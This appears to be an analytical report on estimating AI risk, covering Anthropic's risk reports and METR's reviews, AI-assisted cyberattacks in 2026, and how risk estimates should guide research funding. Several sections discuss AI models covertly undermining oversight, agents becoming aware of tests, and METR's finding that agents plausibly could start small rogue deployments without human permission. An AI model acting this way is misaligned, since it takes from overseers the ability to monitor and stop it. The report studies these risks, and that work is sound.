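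Anthropic thinks harm is unlikely to come from outside the eight pathways it lists, because it has thought carefully about possible pathways and found no others that matter. Mowshowitz objects that a company prepares for the dangers on its own list, so its success against those eight is poor evidence of how it would handle a danger it did not foresee. Kaplan and Garrick added an "other" row to their list of scenarios to cover such omissions, and Anthropic has little evidence for estimating the risk that belongs in that row.

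Anthropic judged from its claims that covered harm was very low, but rated it "low" out of caution. It separately rated engineered harm "low". As Mowshowitz notes, the overall rating would have been at least "low" even without that caution, because the total includes both kinds of harm and can't be smaller than either.

### The claim that carries the most weight

The first claim in the August argument is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. Anthropic bases this on tests in which its models did badly at reasoning and acting without leaving visible signs. If the claim is true, the fact that staff have seen no severe misalignment is good evidence that there is none. Anthropic acknowledges that many of the later claims depend on this one.

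An invented example shows how much the estimated risk depends on how reliably staff would notice misalignment. Suppose Anthropic puts the chance of severe hidden misalignment at 5 percent, then looks for it and finds none. The table compares a case in which staff would notice such misalignment 95 percent of the time with one in which they would notice it only 20 percent of the time. It assumes that they prevent the harm whenever they notice the misalignment.

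| | Staff would notice 95% | Staff would notice 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that misalignment exists, after finding none | 0.26% | 4.0% |
| Share of its harm not prevented | 5% | 80% |
| Product of the two | 1 in 7,600 | 1 in 31 |

The product rises about 250-fold because the same weakness raises both terms. The nuclear engineers' pumps had a similar problem when they shared a power supply.

If Anthropic is 95 percent confident that it is in the left-hand column, the average risk is about 1 in 570, and 93 percent of that risk comes from the 5 percent chance that it is in the right-hand column. If its confidence fell to 90 percent, the average risk would nearly double, even though nobody had observed any new harm. A developer can therefore have good reason to raise its rating because of uncertainty alone, as Anthropic did in August.

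Outsiders can't easily judge how confident Anthropic should be. The intrusions during its cybersecurity tests count against high confidence. The office of US Representative Casar noted in a letter to the company that one had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic began looking two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The intrusions show that a model's actions can go unnoticed if nobody looks, even when the model hides nothing. They don't show that the models had covert capabilities, because the company's own records contained the evidence. The models' growing awareness of tests, which cheema examined in Mythos 5.2, is another reason for doubt.

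The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how Anthropic's August report downgraded a safety verdict from February. For eleven months, 133 million exchanges with contractors had run without the filters against biological weapons. The February argument assumed that the filters were on, so refining it would not have revealed the problem. A risk estimate has to include the chance that a safeguard is missing, and when the estimated risk is very low, that chance can be the largest part of it.

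### What "low" means without a number

None of Anthropic's ratings comes with a probability. Two people can agree with every word in the August argument and still hold very different views of the risk. In this example, both have put invented numbers to Anthropic's words and measured harm as a fraction of one full catastrophe:

| Kind of misalignment | First reader | Second reader |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 1 × 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002 | 1 × 0.0001 × 0.1 = 0.00001 |
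| Unknown and pervasive | 0.01 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.0012 | 0.001 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.00009 |
| Unknown and context-dependent | 0.005 × 0.2 = 0.001 | 0.0005 × 0.1 = 0.00005 |
| Total | 0.0024, or 1 in 420 | 0.00015, or 1 in 6,700 |

Each number is a reasonable interpretation of the word it replaces, but the totals differ by a factor of 16. Readers may also apply definitions from other fields. The UN's climate panel uses "very unlikely" for any probability up to 10 percent, and a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe would be alarming.

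The February report comes closest to a numerical estimate of risk in its footnotes, where Anthropic says it was most concerned about sabotage that would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by at least half. To calculate the added risk, a reader also needs the chance of such sabotage and the original likelihood of catastrophe. Suppose the original likelihood is 2 percent and sabotage would raise it to 3 percent. A 1 in 1,000 chance of sabotage would then add 1 in 100,000 to the chance of catastrophe, while a 1 in 10 chance would add 1 in 1,000.

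In February, Anthropic argued that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test", partly because it rated the risks as low, but that conclusion seems to need numbers. For a catastrophe that killed all eight billion people, a chance of 1 in 100,000 means 80,000 expected deaths, and 1 in 1,000 means eight million. Whether the benefits outweigh the risk may depend on which of these chances "low" means. Without numbers, a funder would also struggle to compare the risk with other dangers, or to tell whether the August change was a doubling or a hundredfold increase. Numbers would also let outsiders check whether a developer's estimates tend to be too low, at least for events milder than a catastrophe.

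There are good reasons not to state a number. As with expert surveys, a figure such as 0.24 percent would suggest more precision than the evidence supports. Journalists would quote it without the argument, much as people have quoted the averages from the Delphi study. The people who produce a number may be tempted to adjust uncertain inputs until the total looks acceptable. Companies also have legal and commercial reasons not to write down the probability that they will contribute to a disaster.

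These objections apply more strongly to a single figure than to a range. Anthropic could define "low" as, for example, between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 per year, similar to the tenfold bands Wisakanto and colleagues use. It could also state how confident it is that the true value lies in that range. These estimates would still be judgements, but readers could dispute them more precisely than they can dispute the word "low".

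### METR's reviews

METR's most critical review was of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 report. Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low, but METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Much of the evidence came from a survey about the use of Anthropic's models. METR thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor, and METR's own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". A larger gap was that Anthropic considered full automation but not a large speed-up in research before that point, which could also be dangerous.

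METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone, but since the release of Opus 4.6, METR's own tests had suggested that the model could not automate research in important fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had done so. A report can therefore reach a correct verdict with a weak argument, which is a problem because the next report's argument may be just as weak and its verdict wrong.

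In response, Anthropic prepared changes to the section. METR expected the public version to include them and wrote a second review that took them into account. METR's updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still finds the conclusion inadequately supported.

The August report received two reviews with very different access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed their review but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says they questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

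METR saw extensive private data when it reviewed the section on automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz reports that a related METR assessment estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic's policy refers to a doubling of the earlier rate of progress, so the estimate is just below that level and its upper end is well above it. A yes-or-no verdict on an estimate this close to a limit leaves out most of what the assessor knows. Mowshowitz objects that, despite this estimate, Anthropic judged days later that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold.

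Readers can check little of the evidence behind that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Even the researchers who saw the redacted evidence could interpret much of it in more than one way. Outsiders could follow most of the evidence in the misalignment review, but its reviewers could not look beyond what Anthropic had written.

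### Agents inside four companies

A company's own report can't show whether its competitors are safer. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. They also shared private information about what the models could do and how staff used and monitored them. The assessment covered February 16 to March 16. METR assessed companies rather than particular models, so it did not have to wait for a release, and it included models for internal use from the start.

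METR asked whether AI agents could start a rogue deployment, a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Means are the harmful actions agents can take, motive is whether they might attempt them, and opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards. A rogue deployment requires all three, so a company can reduce the risk by removing any one. METR did not assign a probability to each and multiply them, as a scenario model would.

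METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against efforts to find and stop them. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months. The finding does not include an estimate of how often agents would start such deployments.

At about the same time, Anthropic rated the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". The two conclusions are compatible because they concern different events. A small rogue deployment that staff quickly shut down would confirm METR's finding but add almost nothing to the expected catastrophic harm that Anthropic rated. The gap between the two risks depends on how well companies can find and stop such deployments, so that ability is a good subject for research.

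The four companies that took part had considerable influence over the exercise, although they could not veto METR's public report. Any company could leave without public notice before approving the use of its private information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth withdrew after seeing an unfavorable draft. Companies could also redact or anonymize their private information, and METR mentioned this only when it considered the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions. To keep good relations with the companies, METR avoided inviting comparisons between them and left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to the overall assessment.

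These limits probably removed more bad news than good. The finding that small rogue deployments were plausible is fairly credible because it was published despite them. The reassuring finding, that no deployment could have been made highly robust, is more open to question because a company with weaker defenses could have withdrawn from the exercise. METR stands by both conclusions.

METR tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026. A repeat would test the prediction about robustness if it used the same definitions and included the same companies. METR's November assessment of Anthropic went into more depth but doesn't test the prediction, because it covered only one company and focused on how fast AI was accelerating research.

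### What other developers publish

Other developers often report whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability instead of rating the risk. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, the document that Google DeepMind published with Gemini 4 Argon lists two such levels, one for automating AI research and one for accelerating it, and marks both as not reached. FutureSearch estimates about a 31 percent chance that Google DeepMind will report reaching one of them by the end of 2027. OpenAI's decision to slow the release of Astra, which Axios reported, also depended on a level of hacking ability.

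A threshold is easier to act on than a rating, because a company can decide in advance what it will do when a model crosses it. But the risk can change while a model stays on the same side of the threshold. It could rise if customers gave a model below the threshold ten times as many sensitive tasks, or fall if a company improved the safeguards on a model that had already crossed it. In METR's view, Anthropic's July models may have passed an early warning threshold while the catastrophic risk was still low. A funder who knew only whether a model had crossed a threshold would not know how much harm to expect, or whether better safeguards would reduce it.

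## AI-assisted cyberattacks as a test of whether the evidence agrees

Hacking is the AI risk with the widest range of evidence. Developers test their models for hacking ability, experts have ranked the risk, analysts have modeled it, and governments reported a sharp rise in real attacks in the autumn of 2026. Comparing these sources shows how far they agree. If they do, a funder has more reason to trust a survey or a scenario model about a risk for which there is no other evidence.

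Two sets of forecasts from late 2025 can be compared. SaferAI's nine cyber models implied that the best AI of October 2025 would increase annual harm in seven of nine kinds of attack. The experts in the Delphi study estimated a 21 percent chance that weapons and cyberattacks would lead to a catastrophic outcome by September 2030 if nobody added protections.

### A register of published attacks

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) is a public register of cyberattacks since 2023 in which attackers used AI, or in which credible sources suspect they did. Its creator, Miessler, compiles it from published reports and describes it in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (2026). It listed 289 attacks on November 17, 2026.

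| Year | Attacks | AI only assisted a human | AI ran at least part of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 67 | 13 |
| 2026, to November 17 | 177 | 98 | 79 |

The register grades the evidence that attackers used AI in each of its 289 cases. It grades 146 as "confirmed", meaning that the AI provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator reported the use of AI and had evidence, such as recovered prompts. Another 110 are "strong", usually because a security firm inferred the use of AI from traces such as code that looked machine-written. The remaining 33 are "suspected". Only 57 cases were reported by two or more independent publishers.

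The grades don't measure damage. One entry is a failed attempt to deceive Ferrari with a cloned voice. Five of the 27 entries for 2024 come from one disclosure in February, when OpenAI and Microsoft exposed five state-linked groups that had used ChatGPT. IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026) describes a hacker who reportedly used AI agents to breach more than 100 company websites for $50. A campaign like that would also count only once, because each entry is one operation.

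At the same pace, 2026 would end with about 200 attacks, 2.5 times as many as 2025. The register includes a warning that it shows what people noticed and wrote up, which may differ from what happened. As with other incident counts, some of the growth may come from better reporting.

The mix of reported attacks is more informative than the total. On an annual basis, reported attacks in which AI only assisted rose about 1.7-fold from 2025 to 2026, while those in which it ran at least part of the attack rose about sevenfold. Better reporting in general would have raised both counts by about the same factor. Journalists and security firms probably find the second kind more interesting, which would explain some of the difference, but it seems unlikely to explain all of a fourfold gap.

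### What governments reported

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave two rather different accounts in November. On November 3 it pointed to the large number of software flaws that companies were finding and fixing, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited them (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The two statements may concern different attacks, but if they concern the same ones, experts took about two months to notice the rise.

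The attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let an AI model carry out an attack step by step. Developers had designed these for organizations to test their own defenses, but the attackers combined them with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC found that the weaknesses they exploited were not new, and judged that the tools gave them no abilities beyond those of a typical attacker. But the frameworks worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. They were also easy to detect, and ordinary security practice could have prevented nearly everything the NCSC saw.

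The FBI followed on December 5 with *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The FBI said the campaigns had begun by October and that their targets included governments and police forces. It did not say how many incidents there had been (ThreatRoundup, 2026, *FBI*). Earlier that week, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had said that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*).

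Japan has actual counts, because companies there must report breaches of personal data to a government commission within three to five days of discovering them. *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com, 2026) reports that the commission received 830 reports of unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month from April to June. *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (Xinhua, 2026) gives the September figure as 303. The daily rate of reports rose from about 10 in September to 52 in early October, which is about five times the September rate and eight times the spring rate.

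The commission counts breaches whether or not the attackers used AI, and Nippon.com reports only that AI is believed to have helped with many of them. The data exclude financial and telecommunications firms and may count one attack many times. On November 13 an attack on KARTE, a service that other businesses use to distribute information, led to breaches affecting about 2,200 companies (*Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan*, Jiji Press, 2026). If every affected company filed a report, one such attack could more than double the 2,094 incidents the commission had recorded from April to mid-October.

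The largest breaches suggest that the increase was real. Six of the 2,094 incidents each exposed the data of more than 10 million people. Companies reported four of those six in the first 16 days of October, which made up 8 percent of the period. If the six reports had been spread at random, the chance of such a cluster would be less than one in a thousand. But six is a small sample, some of the breaches may share a cause, and a breach reported in October may have begun months earlier.

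### Losses in the same months

Insurers have seen the rise too. *AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Drive Claims Surge at Japan Insurers* (Sano, 2026) reports a sharp jump in cyber claims at Japan's largest property insurers, and *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes more incidents among businesses. Neither trend shows how much money AI-assisted attacks cost.

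Insurers can't easily work out that amount. Businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk, but it isn't among the top 20 causes of loss in claims data (Hinton, 2026, *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*). Allianz says the gap is partly due to how companies classify claims. A loss that involved AI may appear under cyber, product liability or directors' liability, and most insurers cannot yet track AI's part in it. Allianz finds that confirmed AI losses are fairly low but that companies often underreport AI losses.

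US insurers' results for 2025 provide a baseline from before the autumn rise. Hinton (2026), in *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows*, reports 56,323 cyber claims, 20 percent more than in 2024. But the number of policies rose by 33 percent, so claims per policy fell by about a tenth, though many of the new policies may cover small, low-risk firms. Losses came to 53 percent of premiums, or roughly $5 billion if that rate is applied to all $9.46 billion of premiums. This total includes losses whether or not AI was involved. A similar report for 2026, with claims broken down by month, would show much more clearly whether the autumn attacks were expensive or merely numerous.

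A shortage of investigators may also be hiding part of the rise. *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (Satter, 2026) reports that firms that help victims after a breach have been turning some away. If nobody examines a breach, nobody is likely to find the prompts or machine-written code that would qualify it for the register. The register's count could therefore level off just when attacks are growing fastest.

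### Agreement and conflict

The sources agree that attacks increased. The increase also fits an earlier NCSC forecast that by 2027 AI would almost certainly help attackers exploit known flaws, and so increase attacks on systems without the latest security fixes. But the sources are not fully independent of each other. The register draws on government warnings and security firms' reports, and both the British and American warnings focus on one framework, Artex. Japan's count is the most independent, because the law requires companies to report a breach whether or not AI is in the news.

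| Evidence | What it counts | Period compared | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Hacking Incidents* | Published attacks involving AI | 2025 to 2026 | About 2.5-fold |
| NCSC | AI-assisted attacks it learned of | Since September 2026 | "Marked" |
| Japan's commission | Reported breaches, with or without AI | September to early October 2026 | About fivefold per day |
| US insurers | Claims, with or without AI | 2024 to 2025 | 1.2-fold |

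These increases can't be averaged, because they measure different things over different periods. They also can't confirm the forecasts from 2025. SaferAI estimated annual harm in dollars relative to a world in which criminals had no AI, and none of the counts subtracts such a baseline. A bad autumn for data breaches is compatible with the Delphi experts' 21 percent chance of a catastrophe, but also with a 1 percent chance.

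The evidence conflicts on how the harm grows. The NCSC's account is mostly about speed, scale and persistence, and the hacker with the hundred websites is an extreme case of one person making many attempts. In SaferAI's models, the number of attempts per attacker was never the main source of uplift. The models covered only nine kinds of attack and an AI that predates Artex, so the events of the autumn do not refute them, but they do suggest that any update should allow for a much larger increase in attempts.

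Officials also disagree about whether AI has created new kinds of attack. In August US agencies described AI-generated scripts aimed at industrial controllers as an "evolution" in attackers' capabilities, although the same campaign exploited known flaws (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*). In November the NCSC saw only familiar weaknesses. Yet on December 1 it wrote of "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, which contained no deliberately planted flaws (KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*). The two statements are compatible because the test measured what leading models can do, while the attackers were using cheap ones. The reassuring part of the November account may therefore hold only until cheap models catch up.

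### Three possible causes

A rise in recorded attacks can come from more capable models, more attackers or better detection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 attackers each make 20 attempts a year, 5 percent of attempts succeed, and 10 percent of the successes become public. There are then 100 successful attacks, of which 10 are public. Several different changes would raise the public count to 25:

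| Change | Public attacks | All successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Better models raise the success rate to 12.5 percent | 25 | 250 |
| The number of attackers rises to 250 | 25 | 250 |
| Better detection raises the public share to 25 percent | 25 | 100 |
| All three rise by about 36 percent | 25 | 184 |

The history of Artex suggests wider access. Its developers released it as free software in July, and attackers were misusing it within weeks. It disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on October 8, but ThreatRoundup cites a search of internet records up to late November that found 8,427 exposed Artex control panels, 90 percent of which first appeared after October 8. But some panels belong to researchers and security testers, one attacker may run several, and established criminals may have switched tools. Miessler has linked only 26 attacker groups to all the open-source frameworks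 of this kind, so hardly anything is known about who runs the panels.

Better models may also have contributed to the rise that the NCSC dates to September. The rise followed the release of Artex, a free program, which suggests that Artex triggered it, but the program might have been useless with the open models of a year earlier. Testers could check by running Artex on the same practice network with an open model from 2025 and one from late 2026. The register can't settle the question because it lists the model for only 119 of its 289 cases.

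Detection changed after November 13, when the FBI published advice on recognizing Artex, which can leave the word "artex" in the traffic it sends. Defenders could then identify attacks they might previously have logged as ordinary ones. The NCSC warns that future frameworks may be harder to detect. If they are, the number of recognized attacks could fall while the real number rose. Changes in detection affect Japan's figures less, since companies there report a breach whatever tool caused it, although alarmed companies may have searched their systems more thoroughly in October.

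Researchers could remove much of the effect of detection by keeping decoy servers online for years with the same settings. The number of attacks on them would not depend on news coverage or on what victims disclose. Security firms could also search their logs from the spring for the signs they now use to identify automated attacks. To separate new attackers from busier ones, police and AI companies would need to publish the number of distinct groups they detect and the number of victims per group. If the number of groups grew while victims per group stayed level, most of the rise would be due to new attackers. A rise in victims per group would point to better models or tools.

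### The present level of the risk

Criminals and state-linked hackers almost certainly now use AI agents in real attacks. AI-assisted attacks were very likely (perhaps 95 percent) more frequent in autumn 2026 than in the spring, and their frequency likely at least doubled. These probabilities are judgements, and the evidence sets no useful upper limit on the increase. Japan had about 45 more breach reports a day in early October than in the spring, and AI could be responsible for almost none of them or almost all.

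The annual cost is much less certain. If AI raised insured cyber losses in the United States by a tenth from their 2025 level, it would add about $500 million a year, and if it doubled them, it would add $5 billion. Nothing published so far rules out either figure, and both leave out uninsured victims and the rest of the world. The known attacks mostly exploited weaknesses that their victims could have fixed, so they also provide little evidence about the tail risk from an attack that good security would not stop.

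## How a risk estimate should affect a research budget

A grant does the most good where the next dollar prevents the most harm. That depends on the size of the risk, how far research can reduce it, and how much other funders already spend on it. A foundation could accept that AI adds $500 million a year to insured cyber losses in the United States and still not know whether to pay for research on AI-assisted attacks, because that figure measures only the size of the risk.

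### What the next dollar prevents

Economists call the effect of one more unit of spending the marginal value of that spending. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each doubling of research spending on a problem prevents another 5 percent of the harm that problem causes each year.

| | Larger problem | Smaller problem |
|---|---|---|
| Annual harm | $5 billion | $200 million |
| Existing research spending | $500 million | $2 million |
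| Share of harm prevented by another $1 million | 0.014% | 2.9% |
| Harm prevented by another $1 million | $720,000 | $5.8 million |

The smaller problem causes one twenty-fifth as much harm as the larger one, but the next million dollars spent on it would prevent eight times as much harm. This is because an extra million raises the smaller problem's $2 million budget by half and hardly changes the larger problem's $500 million budget. Funders call a problem neglected when it receives little money for its size. The next million would prevent more harm on the larger problem if research worked much better there. For example, if each doubling of the larger problem's research budget prevented 50 percent of its harm, the next million would prevent $7.2 million of harm.

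Neglect is only a rough guide to where money will help. Some problems receive little funding because experts have tried to solve them and failed. A new field may also need data, equipment and trained people before a small grant can achieve anything.

The Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, gives some idea of how a risk's size can differ from how much it can be reduced. Competition between developers or states had a lower estimated chance of catastrophe than AI with dangerous capabilities, but the experts expected mitigations to lower both by nearly 10 percentage points. The difference between the two risks is small compared with the survey's uncertainty. The study also concludes that reducing the remaining risk will require measures such as regulation, liability and mandatory insurance, which make developers bear costs that now fall on the public. If so,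 research grants can reduce that remaining risk only by helping governments design such rules.

### How medical research money follows disease

In medicine, researchers have tested how closely research funding follows the harm that diseases cause. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the world's largest public funder of health research. A disease's burden is usually measured in disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs). One DALY is one year of healthy life lost to early death or disability.

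In 1996, disease burden explained 39 percent of the variation in NIH funding between diseases, according to *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease* (Gillum, Gouveia and colleagues, 2011). In 1998 Congress asked the Institute of Medicine, an advisory body, to review how the NIH set priorities, and the institute recommended giving burden more weight. *Exploring static and dynamic relationships between burden of disease and research funding* reports that the share of variation that burden explained had fallen to 33 percent by 2006. *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category in 2008 and 2019* (Ballreich, Gross and colleagues, 2021) reports a share of 29 percent for 46 diseases in 2019. In that paper's data, a disease with twice the burden of another received about 46 percent more money on average.

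Diseases' research funding in 2008 alone explained 88 percent of the variation in their 2019 funding, and adding burden and treatment cost raised the figure only to 89 percent. Diseases whose burden grew did not reliably gain funding, and when they did, funding could grow more slowly than burden. Between 2008 and 2019, drug use disorders' share of the national disease burden rose by 58 percent, while research funding for them rose by 25 percent after inflation.

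Carter and Gevorkian (2024) found an even weaker link in *The persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding and disease burdens*. Among 26 conditions in 2019, no measure of burden explained more than about 5 percent of the variation in funding, even after they excluded HIV, the most extreme case. The two results probably differ partly because Ballreich and colleagues took logarithms, which compare diseases in proportional terms, while Carter and Gevorkian compared raw shares of funding and burden. With raw shares, a few very large budgets could hide a pattern among the other diseases.

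Funding per DALY, calculated from Ballreich and colleagues' figures for 2019, varies more than 300-fold:

| Disease | DALYs lost in the US | NIH funding | Funding per DALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV/AIDS | 415,000 | $3,037 million | $7,312 |
| Alzheimer's and other dementias | 2.03 million | $2,398 million | $1,183 |
| Breast cancer | 1.40 million | $709 million | $505 |
| Ischemic heart disease | 8.95 million | $1,443 million | $161 |
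| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 5.02 million | $112 million | $22 |

Carter and Gevorkian consider the mismatch a long-standing inefficiency and argue that matching funding to disease burden more closely would do more to reduce disease. They suspect that successful laboratories keep winning grants for the same diseases regardless of how the burden changes. They also criticize Congress for greatly increasing Alzheimer's funding in 2016, when the disease's share of the burden had not changed. The sudden increase strained the NIH's staff, and some researchers added references to Alzheimer's to barely related proposals.

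HIV shows why a formula shouldn't set research budgets by disease burden. The American burden of HIV is small today partly because earlier research produced drugs that keep patients alive, so the formula would have cut research funding as those drugs succeeded. HIV research also helped scientists develop treatments for hepatitis C. An AI funder who set budgets by incident counts would make a similar mistake, abandoning research on a hazard as soon as defenses against it began to work.

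Another objection to matching is that money should go where scientists have promising ideas, which may not be where the burden is greatest. Ballreich and colleagues accept this, but they doubt that the same diseases would offer the best opportunities for more than a decade. The 88 percent figure is therefore stronger evidence of a problem than the 29 percent figure. None of these studies measured how much illness another dollar would prevent, so a weak link between funding and burden does not prove waste. A sensible compromise is to require funders to explain budgets that stay far out of line with burden, but not to require that the two match.

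### When a better estimate is worth paying for

Estimating a risk more accurately costs money that could pay for prevention. The value of information is how much a funder can expect to improve a decision by studying something uncertain first.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a funder has one grant to give. Project A would certainly avert $40 million of harm. Project B addresses a poorly understood risk. If the risk is high, which has a 10 percent chance, B would avert $200 million of harm, and otherwise only $5 million. B would therefore avert an expected $24.5 million (0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 5), so the funder should choose A.

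If the funder could first learn whether the risk was high, it would choose B if it was and A if it was not. The expected result would be 0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 40, or $56 million. That is $16 million more than choosing A without learning this, so no study of this risk can be worth more than $16 million to this decision.

Real studies are sometimes wrong. Suppose a study reports a high risk in 80 percent of cases where the risk is high, and in 20 percent of cases where it is low.

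| Study reports | Probability of this result | Chance that the risk is high | Expected result of B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 26% | 31% | $65 million | B |
| Low risk | 74% | 2.7% | $10.3 million | A ($40 million) |

The expected result is now 0.26 × 65 + 0.74 × 40, or $46.5 million, so the study is worth $6.5 million. It has value even though more than two-thirds of its warnings are false alarms, because B averts so much harm when a warning is correct.

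The $6.5 million is the value of the harm averted, not necessarily the amount the funder should pay for the study. If the study's cost comes out of the grant, and a smaller grant averts proportionally less harm, the funder should spend at most 14 percent of the grant on the study. If the study costs more than that, the funder would do better to give the whole grant to A immediately.

A study can't improve a funding decision if no result would change the choice. In this example, B is better only if the chance of a high risk is above about 18 percent. A less accurate study might detect a high risk 60 percent of the time and give a false alarm 40 percent of the time when the risk is low. A warning from that study would raise the funder's estimate of the chance from 10 to 14 percent, and the funder would still choose A. Even a perfectly accurate study would not help if its results came after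 the funder had committed the money.

The same test applies to the evidence on AI. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the laboratory trial in biology helped lower the median forecast of a severe outbreak from 0.3 to 0.2 percent a year. That drop would change the decision of a funder who considered biosecurity research worthwhile only if the risk exceeded 0.25 percent a year. A funder with a threshold of 0.1 percent would have made the same grants without the trial.

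### High-risk and low-risk worlds

Bates makes a broader case for paying for information in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay about the danger that a future AI system escapes human control and permanently disempowers humanity. No such system exists yet, but research on it competes for the same money as research on present-day risks. Bates asked 42 people interested in the subject to estimate the probability of each of six steps toward such a catastrophe, assuming that someone builds an AI with general intelligence. Multiplying their average answers gives 18.7 percent. After modeling the uncertainty in each step, Bates reached a best estimate of 1.6 percent and thought the true risk was more likely than not below 3 percent.

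A simpler example shows how the typical risk can be so much lower than the average. Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 90 percent or 10 percent, independently of the others.

| Steps with a 90% probability | Chance of this combination | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 1 in 8 | 72.9% |
| Two | 3 in 8 | 8.1% |
| One | 3 in 8 | 0.9% |
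| None | 1 in 8 | 0.1% |

The average risk is 12.5 percent, but there is a 50 percent chance that the true risk is below 1 percent. The chance that it exceeds the average is only one in eight, and in that case it is very high. Bates therefore recommends spending significantly more to find out whether this is a high-risk or a low-risk world, starting with the probability that alignment will turn out to be easy.

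The argument is a good reason to pay for more information, but not a reason to replace the average with a lower number. If a grant removes a fixed share of the risk, its expected benefit depends on the average, and nearly three-quarters of the average in this example comes from the top row. Bates accepts that most measures that were cost-effective before the essay would still be cost-effective. The result also depends on the steps varying independently. If all three steps were high or low together, the average risk would be 36.5 percent, and half of all cases would be in the top row.

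### Present harms first, or early preparation

The argument about whether to fund work on present or future risks is partly about how much warning people would get. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, and Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) both want most of the effort to go to more urgent harms. Their reasoning has four main premises:

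1. Money, researchers' time and lawmakers' attention are limited.
2. Present harms, such as surveillance, disinformation and biased decisions, are real, and people can act on them now.
3. Extinction caused by a superintelligent AI is very unlikely, or at least remote.
4. People will have time to respond if the danger grows.

On the last premise, Richards and colleagues point out that AI depends on people for its electricity, chips and raw materials. Someone would have to automate mines, power stations and factories before an AI could do without humans, and people could intervene at each step. Neither piece argues that research on extreme risks should stop.

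The first premise is true, but it is just as much a reason to compare both kinds of research by how much harm they prevent. Richards and colleagues object that such comparisons resemble Pascal's wager, in which an infinite penalty outweighs everything else, however unlikely it is. This is a good objection to using infinite stakes, but the estimates here are finite. For example, LEAP's median expert put the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 at between 0.08 and 1 percent, depending on how fast AI advances. A funder can multiply those probabilities by a finite loss, as it would for any other risk.

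Events have weakened the third premise. In July 2025, Brookings found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary technician. By November 2026, METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. But agents still have clear limits. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports that expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers that leading agents had produced in an open-ended test.

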